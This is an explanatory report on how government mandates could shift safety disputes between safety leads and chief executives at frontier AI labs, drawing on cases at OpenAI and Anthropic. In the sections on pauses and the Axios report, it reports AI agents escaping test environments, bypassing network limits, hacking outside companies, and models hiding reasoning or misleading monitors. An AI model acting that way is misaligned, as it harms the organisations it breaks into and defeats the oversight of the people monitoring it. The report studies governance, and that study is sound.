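# Government mandates and safety disputes inside frontier AI labs

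## Who decides on safety inside a frontier lab, and what counts as a government mandate?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each lab usually has a senior employee who judges whether a new model is safe to train, use or release. This report calls that person the "safety lead", because titles differ between labs and change often. The safety lead works under a chief executive who also has to raise money and keep up with rivals, and the two will sometimes disagree about a model. An "override" is a decision by the chief executive to go ahead against the safety lead's advice.

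Governments have begun to write rules for these companies. A mandate is a requirement that a government can enforce against a lab, whereas a lab may drop a voluntary commitment because no authority can enforce it as law. Whether a mandate helps the safety lead in a disagreement depends a good deal on who had authority over each decision beforehand.

### One model, from training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns the roles. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, is the main adviser. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, makes the decision. A committee of the board can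 review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model opens a new route to such harm. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for High capability and during training itself for Critical capability, and it has promised to halt development until it has specified the training safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. It announced this as its own choice in *Pacing model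 development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

The same post describes one power held by staff well below the chief executive. When automated monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The Chinese outlet IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, adds that a "Control Room" system can stop further model output from a research workload within 35 seconds of a stop command. OpenAI did not say in the August post who may restart a paused run, but under the general rule that would be the chief executive or a delegate.

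The next stage is internal deployment, when the lab uses the model for its own work. IT之家 reports that OpenAI staff can at this stage give a model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) says that governance of internal deployment across the industry "appears absent". It also explains that a lab would want to move quickly here because its researchers are its scarcest labour, and a model that does part of their work puts the company further ahead.

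Their April 2025 verdict no longer applies to OpenAI, which now requires a review before this stage. But the safety lead's position is still weaker than at release. OpenAI wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, covers internal deployment only "in some cases".

Release has the fullest procedure:

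1. Staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The advisory group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper tests.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on how each route to severe harm is blocked and how much risk remains.
4. The advisory group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes others.
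5. The chief executive or delegate decides, and may accept the remaining risk.

The advisory group has the final say only on whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework. On everything else, OpenAI says that leadership can decide without the group's participation and that the group has no power to "filibuster".

### The chief executive, the board and the owners

Under ordinary company law in Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, the board of directors manages a corporation's business or directs the people who do. The board appoints the chief executive and can remove them. It leaves most of the running of the company to the chief executive, including hiring, budgets and how departments are organized, unless it has reserved a matter for itself.

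Legally, the safety lead is mostly an ordinary employee. The chief executive can usually reassign or dismiss the lead, cut the team's budget, or place the team under someone keener to launch, all without an override. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whichever account is right, management can normally order a reorganisation of that kind.

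The board's power to reverse a decision also depends on whether it hears about the disagreement. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) made this point about the first version of OpenAI's framework. The chief executive chose the members of the advisory group, nothing in the framework protected them from removal, and the board relied on that group and the preparedness team for information. The second version still lets leadership appoint the members and keeps their one-year terms. Caputo's concern therefore still applies, although the board can now demand reports directly if it knows what to ask for.

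Each of the three labs has an unusual owner or overseer in addition to the ordinary corporate structure. Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has appointed the directors of the company that runs the business. The safety committee belongs to the foundation's board, so it does not report to the chief executive.

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes the original plan, which was for the trust to elect a majority of the board within four years. Since April 2026 the trust can also request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. None of these is a power to stop a model, but directors elected by the trust could help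 to replace the chief executive. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. In the opinion of one commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the board could therefore dismiss the chief executive on public-interest grounds and win in court.

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company. DeepMind's chief executive reports to another executive, so a dispute there can go up one more level of management before it reaches a board. Alphabet's board also oversees a very large advertising and cloud business, and the company's two founders hold about half of the shareholder votes.

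### What holds a lab to its safety framework

A safety framework, such as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, is a document in which a lab publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Twelve companies published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists features that recur in these frameworks, including conditions for halting development, arrangements for oversight, and a procedure for changing the policy.

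Where no law applies, a lab keeps to its framework because breaking it may lead staff to resign or speak out, and customers and officials to trust the company less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that companies respond to public evaluation, particularly where reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. OpenAI's rules add a little to this pressure. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material, so an override of that recommendation would be hard to hide from staff.

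The weakness of a lab's safety framework is that the lab can rewrite it. At OpenAI, an advisory group recommends changes to the framework and the chief executive decides, as with releases. OpenAI has also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Anthropic has issued at least six versions of its policy since September 2023, including the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and at least one later version. Many of the changes may be sensible, as the science is young. But when a safety lead relies on the framework in a dispute, the other side can usually amend it.

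The frameworks are often vaguely worded. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. The frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for the most important steps, including pausing development, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75 per cent on that criterion; the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping a "Responsible Scaling Officer". The scores rate the written frameworks, and a lab's actual practice might be better or worse.

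### Six kinds of government pressure

A government can push a lab to take more care in several ways. The table ranks them from weakest to strongest legal force and gives, for each, an argument that a safety lead could not have used before.

| Instrument | What the government does | What the safety lead can now tell the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Asks the lab to test, delay or share something | "Officials have asked for this and will notice if we refuse." |
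| Voluntary agreement | Obtains the lab's public promise | "You signed this, and people will hold you to it." |
| Disclosure duty | Requires the lab to publish or report certain facts | "We have to report this, so we need a reason we can defend in public." |
| Duty to follow a published framework | Penalises the lab for departing from its own framework | "Going ahead would break the law as well as our policy." |
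| Required audit | Makes the lab open its records to an outside assessor | "An outsider will read my assessment next to your decision." |
| Blocking power | Can stop a model's training, internal deployment or release | "They can stop this model even if you approve it." |

The disclosure duty is the first instrument on the list that counts as a mandate, because a government can enforce it, unlike requests and voluntary agreements.

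Voluntary commitments can bind a lab quite loosely. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. In November OpenAI announced assessors from four organisations. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the access over time. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme because "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything", but noted that the company tied it to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement, without mentioning Altman's larger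 promise. Anyone inside OpenAI who wanted the access Altman had described could cite his promise and the bad press, but had no legal argument.

Under the terms of that programme, Apollo Research, one of the four organisations, can publish findings that OpenAI dislikes, but it can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI agreed to those terms and could presumably decline to renew them. If the audit were required, a statute or a regulator could set the terms instead.

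California already requires labs to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Stelling and colleagues add that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The vagueness of the frameworks matters here because if a framework lets the chief executive accept the remaining risk, an override may comply with it.

A request with no legal force may still influence a chief executive more than a reporting duty with a small fine, if the government making the request is also a large customer. The ranking also doesn't show which instrument governments will choose for the newest proposals. For example, OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, but did not settle how anyone would enforce them or what part governments would play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*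 (2026).

### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about mandates tend to conflate the claims that a mandate makes labs safer, that it changes who wins when the safety lead and the chief executive disagree, and that it changes which disagreements arise.

Whether a mandate improves safety is a separate question from whether it helps a lab's safety lead win internal disputes. A law might reduce risk by forcing a lab to secure its models against theft, but if everyone inside already agreed on that, the law hasn't helped the safety lead win anything. Or a safety lead might win a two-month delay that a less careful rival uses to get ahead, which makes it hard to say whether the world is safer. Answering the first question takes evidence about accidents and near misses across the industry. The second is narrower, but it depends on decisions inside companies, which are hardly easier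 to observe from outside.

How often a safety lead wins disputes is easily confused with how often disputes arise. In a hypothetical lab, the chief executive plans ten risky launches in a year, the safety lead objects to all of them, and eight go ahead. A new law then leads the chief executive to drop six of ten such plans before anyone objects. The safety lead objects to the other four, where the law is unclear, and loses every time. The safety lead's success rate has fallen from 20 per cent to zero, yet the number of risky launches has halved. Someone who counted only the disputes that arose would conclude that the law had weakened the safety lead.

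A mandate can also create new disputes. Once a framework has legal consequences, people have a reason to argue over its wording or over whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, the legal department oversees updates to the document written for California and the European Union, so the argument about a model may now begin months earlier for the safety lead and involve a lawyer.

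## How have safety disputes inside labs ended without a mandate?

No frontier lab publishes a record of its internal arguments about safety, so outsiders learn of them from court testimony, resignation statements, company announcements and news reports citing unnamed sources. The best-known early disputes took place at OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, when no American law required a lab to review a model before releasing it. By 2026 California's law on safety frameworks was in force, so later cases are weaker evidence of how disputes end without a mandate.

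### GPT-4 Turbo and the removal of Sam Altman

In 2023 an internal safety board at OpenAI reviewed new models before release. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, later testified that Sam Altman told her the lawyers had cleared a new model to skip this review. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reports that when a lawyer asked Murati whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, testified that the model was GPT-4 Turbo. She also said that Altman had misrepresented the legal department, according to a news report that SarkariForms reposted.

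Both women testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, brought over its conversion into a for-profit company. They spoke under oath, which makes this evidence stronger than most of what outsiders know about safety disputes. But Musk owns a competing lab, and his lawyers had a strong incentive to bring out testimony that made Altman look dishonest. Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not tried to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Because the suit was about the for-profit conversion, the verdict doesn't settle whose account of GPT-4 Turbo is right.

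It is also unclear whether the model skipped the review. Musk's lawyer contended that it did, and asked an expert on nonprofit boards to assume so. The expert replied that a board could not accept such conduct from a chief executive, Piedmont Exedra reported. The reported testimony of Murati and McCauley supports the narrower claim that Altman gave colleagues a false account of legal advice. That could be enough to end a dispute early, because someone who believes the lawyers have approved a release will probably stop objecting unless she asks them herself.

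Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, testified that he spent about a year gathering evidence for the board of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof of alleged* (2026). In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman using its powers under ordinary company law, and no AI law was involved. Staff rebelled, and Microsoft intervened as a major investor. One witness at the trial recalled thinking that OpenAI might fall apart unless Altman returned. OpenAI rehired him within days, and Sutskever and several other directors then left the board.

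People can reasonably disagree about how far this was a safety dispute. The board's public explanation was that Altman "was not consistently candid" with it. A former director told jurors that the reason for voting against him was a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*). GPT-4 Turbo seems to have been one complaint among several. Still, directors can't do much to oversee safety if they don't trust what the chief executive tells them.

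Sutskever had a much stronger formal position than a typical safety lead. He jointly led the team working on the long-term dangers of AI, sat on the board that could fire the chief executive, and voted with the majority to remove Altman. He lost anyway, because the board could not run the company against most of its staff and its largest backer. Altman criticised the way the board handled his removal. If he is right, a better-prepared board might have succeeded with the same powers.

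### The promise of computing power

Sutskever's team, Superalignment, had its own dispute with management. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run models.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen unnamed sources who said the Superalignment team never received anything close to that share. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips in between. Superalignment's quarterly share was small, and leaders routinely refused its extra requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals. Murati, who later testified about the false legal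 clearance, also took part in these decisions, so OpenAI in those years was not simply split between Altman and everyone who cared about safety.

The promise was also unclear. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20 per cent in each year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or very little until the final year. On the last reading, management could refuse almost every request in the first year without breaking the promise. OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months.

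Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to compute got worse after the attempt to remove Altman. A sixth said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. If the five are right, the team may have lost compute because Sutskever voted to remove Altman. The sixth account sounds more like ordinary competition for scarce compute. Several sources also said Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough standing to win arguments about compute, and he had stopped working at OpenAI after Altman's return.

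Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and argued for close testing of models under development, with less emphasis on theories about controlling future ones. The dispute was partly about which safety research is worth doing, and a chief executive can hold Altman's view in good faith. But although OpenAI's promise of compute was public and specific, Leike still had very little leverage if the company refused, because no law required it to keep the promise.

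### Anthropic's delayed release and its abandoned pledge

Anthropic provides the clearest public case of safety staff getting what they asked for. In February 2025, shortly before the planned release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, members of its safety team warned chief executive Dario Amodei that people might be able to use the model to make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing out their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed for testing, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report. After almost a week the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

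The staff could point to a written policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sorted models into safety levels. A level 2 model might give instructions for a biological weapon, but not reliably and not in more detail than a web search. A level 3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge, so it needed stronger protections. If Anthropic could not put them in place at once, it had to weaken the model or postpone the release. The staff's worry therefore quickly became a question that could be tested.

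Amodei called the delay "painful", and it probably was, but it lasted less than a week and the tests supported release. The story also reflects well on him and seems to come partly from him. It's good evidence that a warning about a particular model could reach the chief executive and change the schedule, but much weaker evidence about what he would have done if the tests had gone badly and the fix had taken six months.

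A year later, Anthropic dropped a pledge that had given such warnings part of their force. Its rewritten policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer committed the company to stop development when safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change came amid competition, and Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) described executives who feared that restraint would make them lose the lead.

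A pause by one lab may only let less careful rivals get ahead, so a safety lead could sincerely have supported the change. The rewrite therefore doesn't count as a known override. But before February, Anthropic's safety staff could argue simply that the policy required a halt. After the rewrite, which California's law did not prevent, they would also have to show that Anthropic was far enough ahead of its rivals, and they are not well placed to judge that.

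### The resignations and the Axios report

By February 2026, staff at several labs were already leaving in protest or speaking publicly about the dangers (Axios, 2026). The best-known departure came in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so he was not a safety lead. He warned that AI companies are "gambling with our lives" and said that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Nolan, 2026). He wrote that staff at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful.

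Two senior safety researchers still at Anthropic then agreed with much of what he had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science (research on making models behave as people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He said Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning a system much smarter than people. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes a post by Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing models, saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

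Marks' remark doesn't fit the usual account of worried researchers and complacent bosses. If he is right, a safety lead who brings the chief executive more evidence of danger may change little, because the chief executive already believes the danger is real and thinks that stopping alone would be worse. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives were by then asking governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone.

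David Robinson, who had led the safety team's work on transparency at OpenAI, resigned in October. He praised his former colleagues but wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the necessary care, and that it should learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup stop one human mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, improving its live monitoring and working more with outside testers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). In the accounts by Nolan and Constantin, Coxon and Robinson complain about the companies' pace and direction, but neither names a model that a chief executive released against a safety lead's advice.

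Axios published the broadest report of a split on 24 November 2026. It cited more than two dozen sources at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. They described unreleased models that hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Sources also worried about reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests and can teach it to cheat on them. According to the summary of the report in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, staff were debating whether to release particular models, whether to keep the strongest ones for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

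The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026) presents the conflict as a dispute between rank-and-file researchers and executives over how fast to develop AI. Some employees feared executives would put profit ahead of safety. The researchers also disagreed among themselves, and some thought better technical methods could keep future models under control. Executives argued that AI could bring medical breakthroughs and that if American companies held back, China might overtake them.

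An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if that hurt the company. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Given the number of sources, the disagreement is probably real and fairly widespread. How many people want training to stop is less clear, because "some insiders" could mean three people or fifteen. Inc. Russia noted that outsiders also can't judge how dangerous the models are while the companies keep the models' characteristics secret. The published summaries of the report don't identify any safety lead whom a chief executive overruled.

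### The decisions to pause or delay

While these complaints were building up, OpenAI slowed its Astra model in August 2026. This may have been the first time a lab publicly slowed a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). That same month, Anthropic published a 186-page report and said it would not need to pause its most capable models if staff followed the safeguards in the report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By 9 September, however, Nolan reported that both companies had taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents involving their models.

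OpenAI's August pause was short. On 28 August the company began training a new model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra. It stopped some training again in September. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), attributed the September stop to an agent that got round network restrictions on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it instead to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

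At the end of September OpenAI shelved the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. By 18 November it was calling this a delay and said that developers had needed more time to bring the model up to the company's internal safety standards, according to Inc. Russia.

Anthropic followed on 30 November. Amodei announced that it would delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He called the six-week delay "substantial" in an industry where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. He said the delay would continue if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January. Scripps News reported that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, moved technical staff to safety and security work, and introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained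 model to research its successors.

These announcements show what the companies decided, or at least what they said they had decided, but are less reliable evidence of why. Together with the Claude 3.7 Sonnet case, they suggest that different decisions have different explanations.

| Decision | Best-supported explanation | What else may have contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet for longer, February 2025 | A warning from safety staff | A written policy that called for safeguards or delay |
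| OpenAI pauses some training, August 2026 | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's test results | Public attention after the attack |
| OpenAI pauses some training, September 2026 | Further incidents involving its agents | Pressure from press and officials |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Safety tests and researchers' concerns | The earlier incidents |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | Amodei's own view | Staff warnings, outside findings and investors |

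The halt of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best sign that safety staff had influence at OpenAI. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* attributes it to concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised, while Constantin writes that the model had failed the company's own safety tests. Both explanations can be true, since researchers run the tests. But neither account describes Altman arguing for the launch, and he may have agreed to the halt as soon as he saw the results. OpenAI also already had Astra on the market, so it was giving up an improved model and could keep selling its existing one.

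The two training pauses look more like responses to events. Agents had escaped their test environments and got into other organisations' computers, and a chief executive who continued training would have had to explain that decision to customers and officials. Safety staff may well have pressed for the pauses too, but public accounts don't show it. Both companies were also preparing to go public and wanted to reassure governments that their models were safe, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A short pause could therefore have helped their business as well as safety.

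Amodei said no particular incident prompted Anthropic's November delay. In September he had called for the whole industry to slow down, and his new essay repeated the argument, so his own conviction is the simplest explanation. There were other pressures too. A few weeks earlier, METR had reported that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. The Axios report appeared six days before the announcement, but it probably did not cause the delay, because Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* already mentions the postponed pretraining in its summary of that report.

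Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price in early trading on the day of the Axios report, and rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. The rise is some evidence against the idea that investors will always punish a lab for slowing down, but share prices are an unreliable guide because many things can move them in a day. Amodei wrote that stopping AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable". The employees who wanted training to end got a six-week delay from a chief executive who already believed in going more slowly.

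### When safety staff get their way

Judging by these cases, safety staff do best when they can point to a specific model and a specific test, and the remedy is a delay of weeks. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet case fits this pattern well, and GPT-6.1 Astra fits it fairly well. Safety staff do worse when they want a lasting share of the company's resources or a slower overall strategy. Leike's team needed chips every quarter for years, so management had many chances to say no. A request to test one model for another week is easier to grant, and refusing it is riskier if something then goes wrong.

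The chief executive's agreement seems to matter most. In every case that ended in caution, the chief executive either made the decision or had the authority to reverse it. None of the public accounts describes a safety lead who delayed a model for long when the chief executive was determined to release it. Sutskever and his fellow directors tried to solve the problem by removing the chief executive, but staff and investors undid their decision within days.

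These cases can't reliably show how often safety staff prevail. Disputes that end in a resignation or firing become news, but a chief executive quietly giving the safety team two more weeks does not, so the known disputes could make safety staff look weaker than they are. Companies also have good reason to announce pauses and no reason to announce that they overrode safety staff, which biases the record in the other direction.

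Employees have also had reasons to keep quiet. Kahn reported that people leaving OpenAI had to sign agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. But the threat may still have kept some disputes from before 2024 out of public view. Outsiders know as much as they do about 2023 largely because Musk had the money and motive to sue, and his lawyers could question executives under oath.

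None of these disputes took place at Google DeepMind. Its safety staff and chief executive may agree more often. But according to KTVU, Google took until September 2026 to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies during testing that May, and did so after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Google could probably keep a disagreement between two employees private for much longer.

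## How could a legal duty change the balance between a safety lead and a chief executive?

A chief executive who can overrule the safety lead won't always do so. Economists separate the right to make a decision from actual control over it, and Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call these formal and real authority. In their model a boss and a subordinate choose among projects whose value neither knows at first. Each puts effort into finding out. If the boss learns enough, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate learns enough, she approves his proposal, because her own guess would probably be worse. Her expected payoff is

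E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of her own effort

E is the chance that the superior becomes informed, and e is the chance that the subordinate does. B is what her favourite project is worth to her, and α is the share of that value she can expect when he chooses. The subordinate effectively decides when he is informed and she is not, which has probability (1 − E) × e, even though she could always overrule him.

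Suppose a safety lead works out a new model's dangers 80 per cent of the time, while the chief executive understands them independently 25 per cent of the time. The lead's judgment settles the 60 per cent of cases in which only he understands the dangers. If the chief executive hires her own technical advisers and raises her figure to 75 per cent, the lead's share falls to 20 per cent, although his title and formal rights have not changed.

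Aghion and Tirole's model doesn't fit a lab perfectly. In the model, urgency strengthens subordinates because the boss has no time to investigate. But in a lab, the product team usually proposes the release and the safety lead objects to it, so a rush may strengthen the product team.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority sits only at the top of a firm. If a chief executive promised to defer to the safety lead, the promise would therefore last only as long as she wanted it to, but she can't repeal a law. Aghion and Tirole list the law, contracts and corporate charters among the things that can give a subordinate the right to make a particular decision. Most AI laws instead leave the decision with the chief executive but change its consequences for her and the company.

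### The price of an override

In bargaining theory, each side's strength depends on what it gets if the two can't agree. Without a mandate, the safety lead can give in or resign, and resigning may cost him his salary and some of his shares. The chief executive can launch anyway, losing an employee and perhaps facing a week of bad press, so she has little reason to make concessions.

A legal duty worsens the chief executive's fallback, which is to launch without the safety lead's agreement. Doing so would carry some risk of an investigation and a fine, and under some laws she might be personally liable. The duty can work even if none of this happens, because if she thinks it might, she'll accept a longer delay than she would have before.

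The duty also gives other powerful people in the company a reason to object. The general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, represents the company, not its chief executive. Under American professional rules, company lawyers should generally take a serious violation to the board if executives won't deal with it. The general counsel's job includes judging whether a launch breaks the law, though she may have no opinion on whether the model is too dangerous.

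Delaware courts rarely second-guess directors' honest and careful business decisions, but that protection doesn't cover a knowing decision to break the law, even a profitable one. Since the *Caremark* ruling of 1996, directors of Delaware companies have also had to make a good-faith effort to monitor whether the company obeys the law. If the safety lead tells them that a launch would be illegal, they can't easily leave the matter to management.

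This is an inference from ordinary company law, and no public dispute at a frontier lab has yet tested it. The closest evidence is Mira Murati's testimony about GPT-4 Turbo. If Sam Altman cited the lawyers' approval to her, as she testified, then legal approval mattered inside OpenAI even when no AI law was in force.

But lawyers can also make things harder for the safety lead. Their job is to reduce the company's legal exposure, and sometimes the easiest way is to read the law narrowly or advise staff to keep their worries out of email.

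### A written record and an outside reader

A penalty matters only if someone finds out about the breach. A law can require the lab to record its test results, the safety lead's recommendation and the chief executive's reasons for rejecting it. This adds little burden for a chief executive who has good reasons, but one with weak reasons has to sign a document that a regulator or judge may read later. A duty to keep records would routinely produce the kind of evidence that emerged about GPT-4 Turbo only through a lawsuit.

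The safety lead also needs someone to show the record to. In a 2024 open letter quoted by The Hill, AI company employees wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were "not yet regulated". An employee who told an official that a lab had skipped a dangerous-capability test might have been reporting something legal. Once the law requires the test, skipping it is a violation the employee can report. If the law protects him well enough, the safety lead can go to a regulator and keep his job. The chief executive knows this, which strengthens the safety lead's position even if he never goes.

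However, records can make people less candid. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate may tell a boss less when their aims are far apart, because he fears how she will use what she learns. If outsiders will read the safety lead's advice, the chief executive may ask for it in unrecorded conversations instead. The safety lead may soften his written views to keep her trust, or he may object to every model so that nobody can blame him later. If he objects to every model, his colleagues and the regulator will soon stop paying attention.

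### A chief executive with tied hands

Chief executives are under pressure too, particularly from investors. Schelling (1956) explains in *An Essay on Bargaining* why a person in that position might want less freedom: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows he would pay more, so his refusal to go higher isn't convincing. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, in which he loses $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would walk away. If the seller can see the bet and can't undo it, his best choice is to accept $16,000.

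A chief executive who privately wants more time for testing has trouble holding out against her investors, because they know she could launch if they pushed hard enough. A legal duty lets her say truthfully that she has no choice. Schelling makes a similar point about American negotiators, whose position is firm when Congress has limited them by law and obviously won't meet again in time to change it.

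Dario Amodei delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet during an investment round without a law to cite as the reason. A chief executive with less control over her company, or a longer delay to defend, might need such a law to justify the delay to investors. A lab's own safety framework is a poor substitute because investors know she can amend it, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

Schelling also describes how such commitments fail. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses, which would leave the third party with nothing. Similarly, a lab or its investors can ask a regulator for a waiver or ask legislators for a weaker law. The decision then rests with a government official, which helps the safety lead only if that official is harder to persuade than the chief executive.

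A chief executive can also make binding commitments. Announcing a launch date and signing contracts with customers makes it harder for her to give in to the safety lead. Schelling points out that when both sides can bind themselves, the advantage goes to whoever does it first. A law already in force comes before any launch date, so the sales team has to plan around it.

### Rivals under the same rule

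The hardest objection for a safety lead to answer will be that delay only lets a less careful competitor take the market. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both cooperated. AI might be safer if every lab slowed down, but a lab that does so alone may just lose to its competitors.

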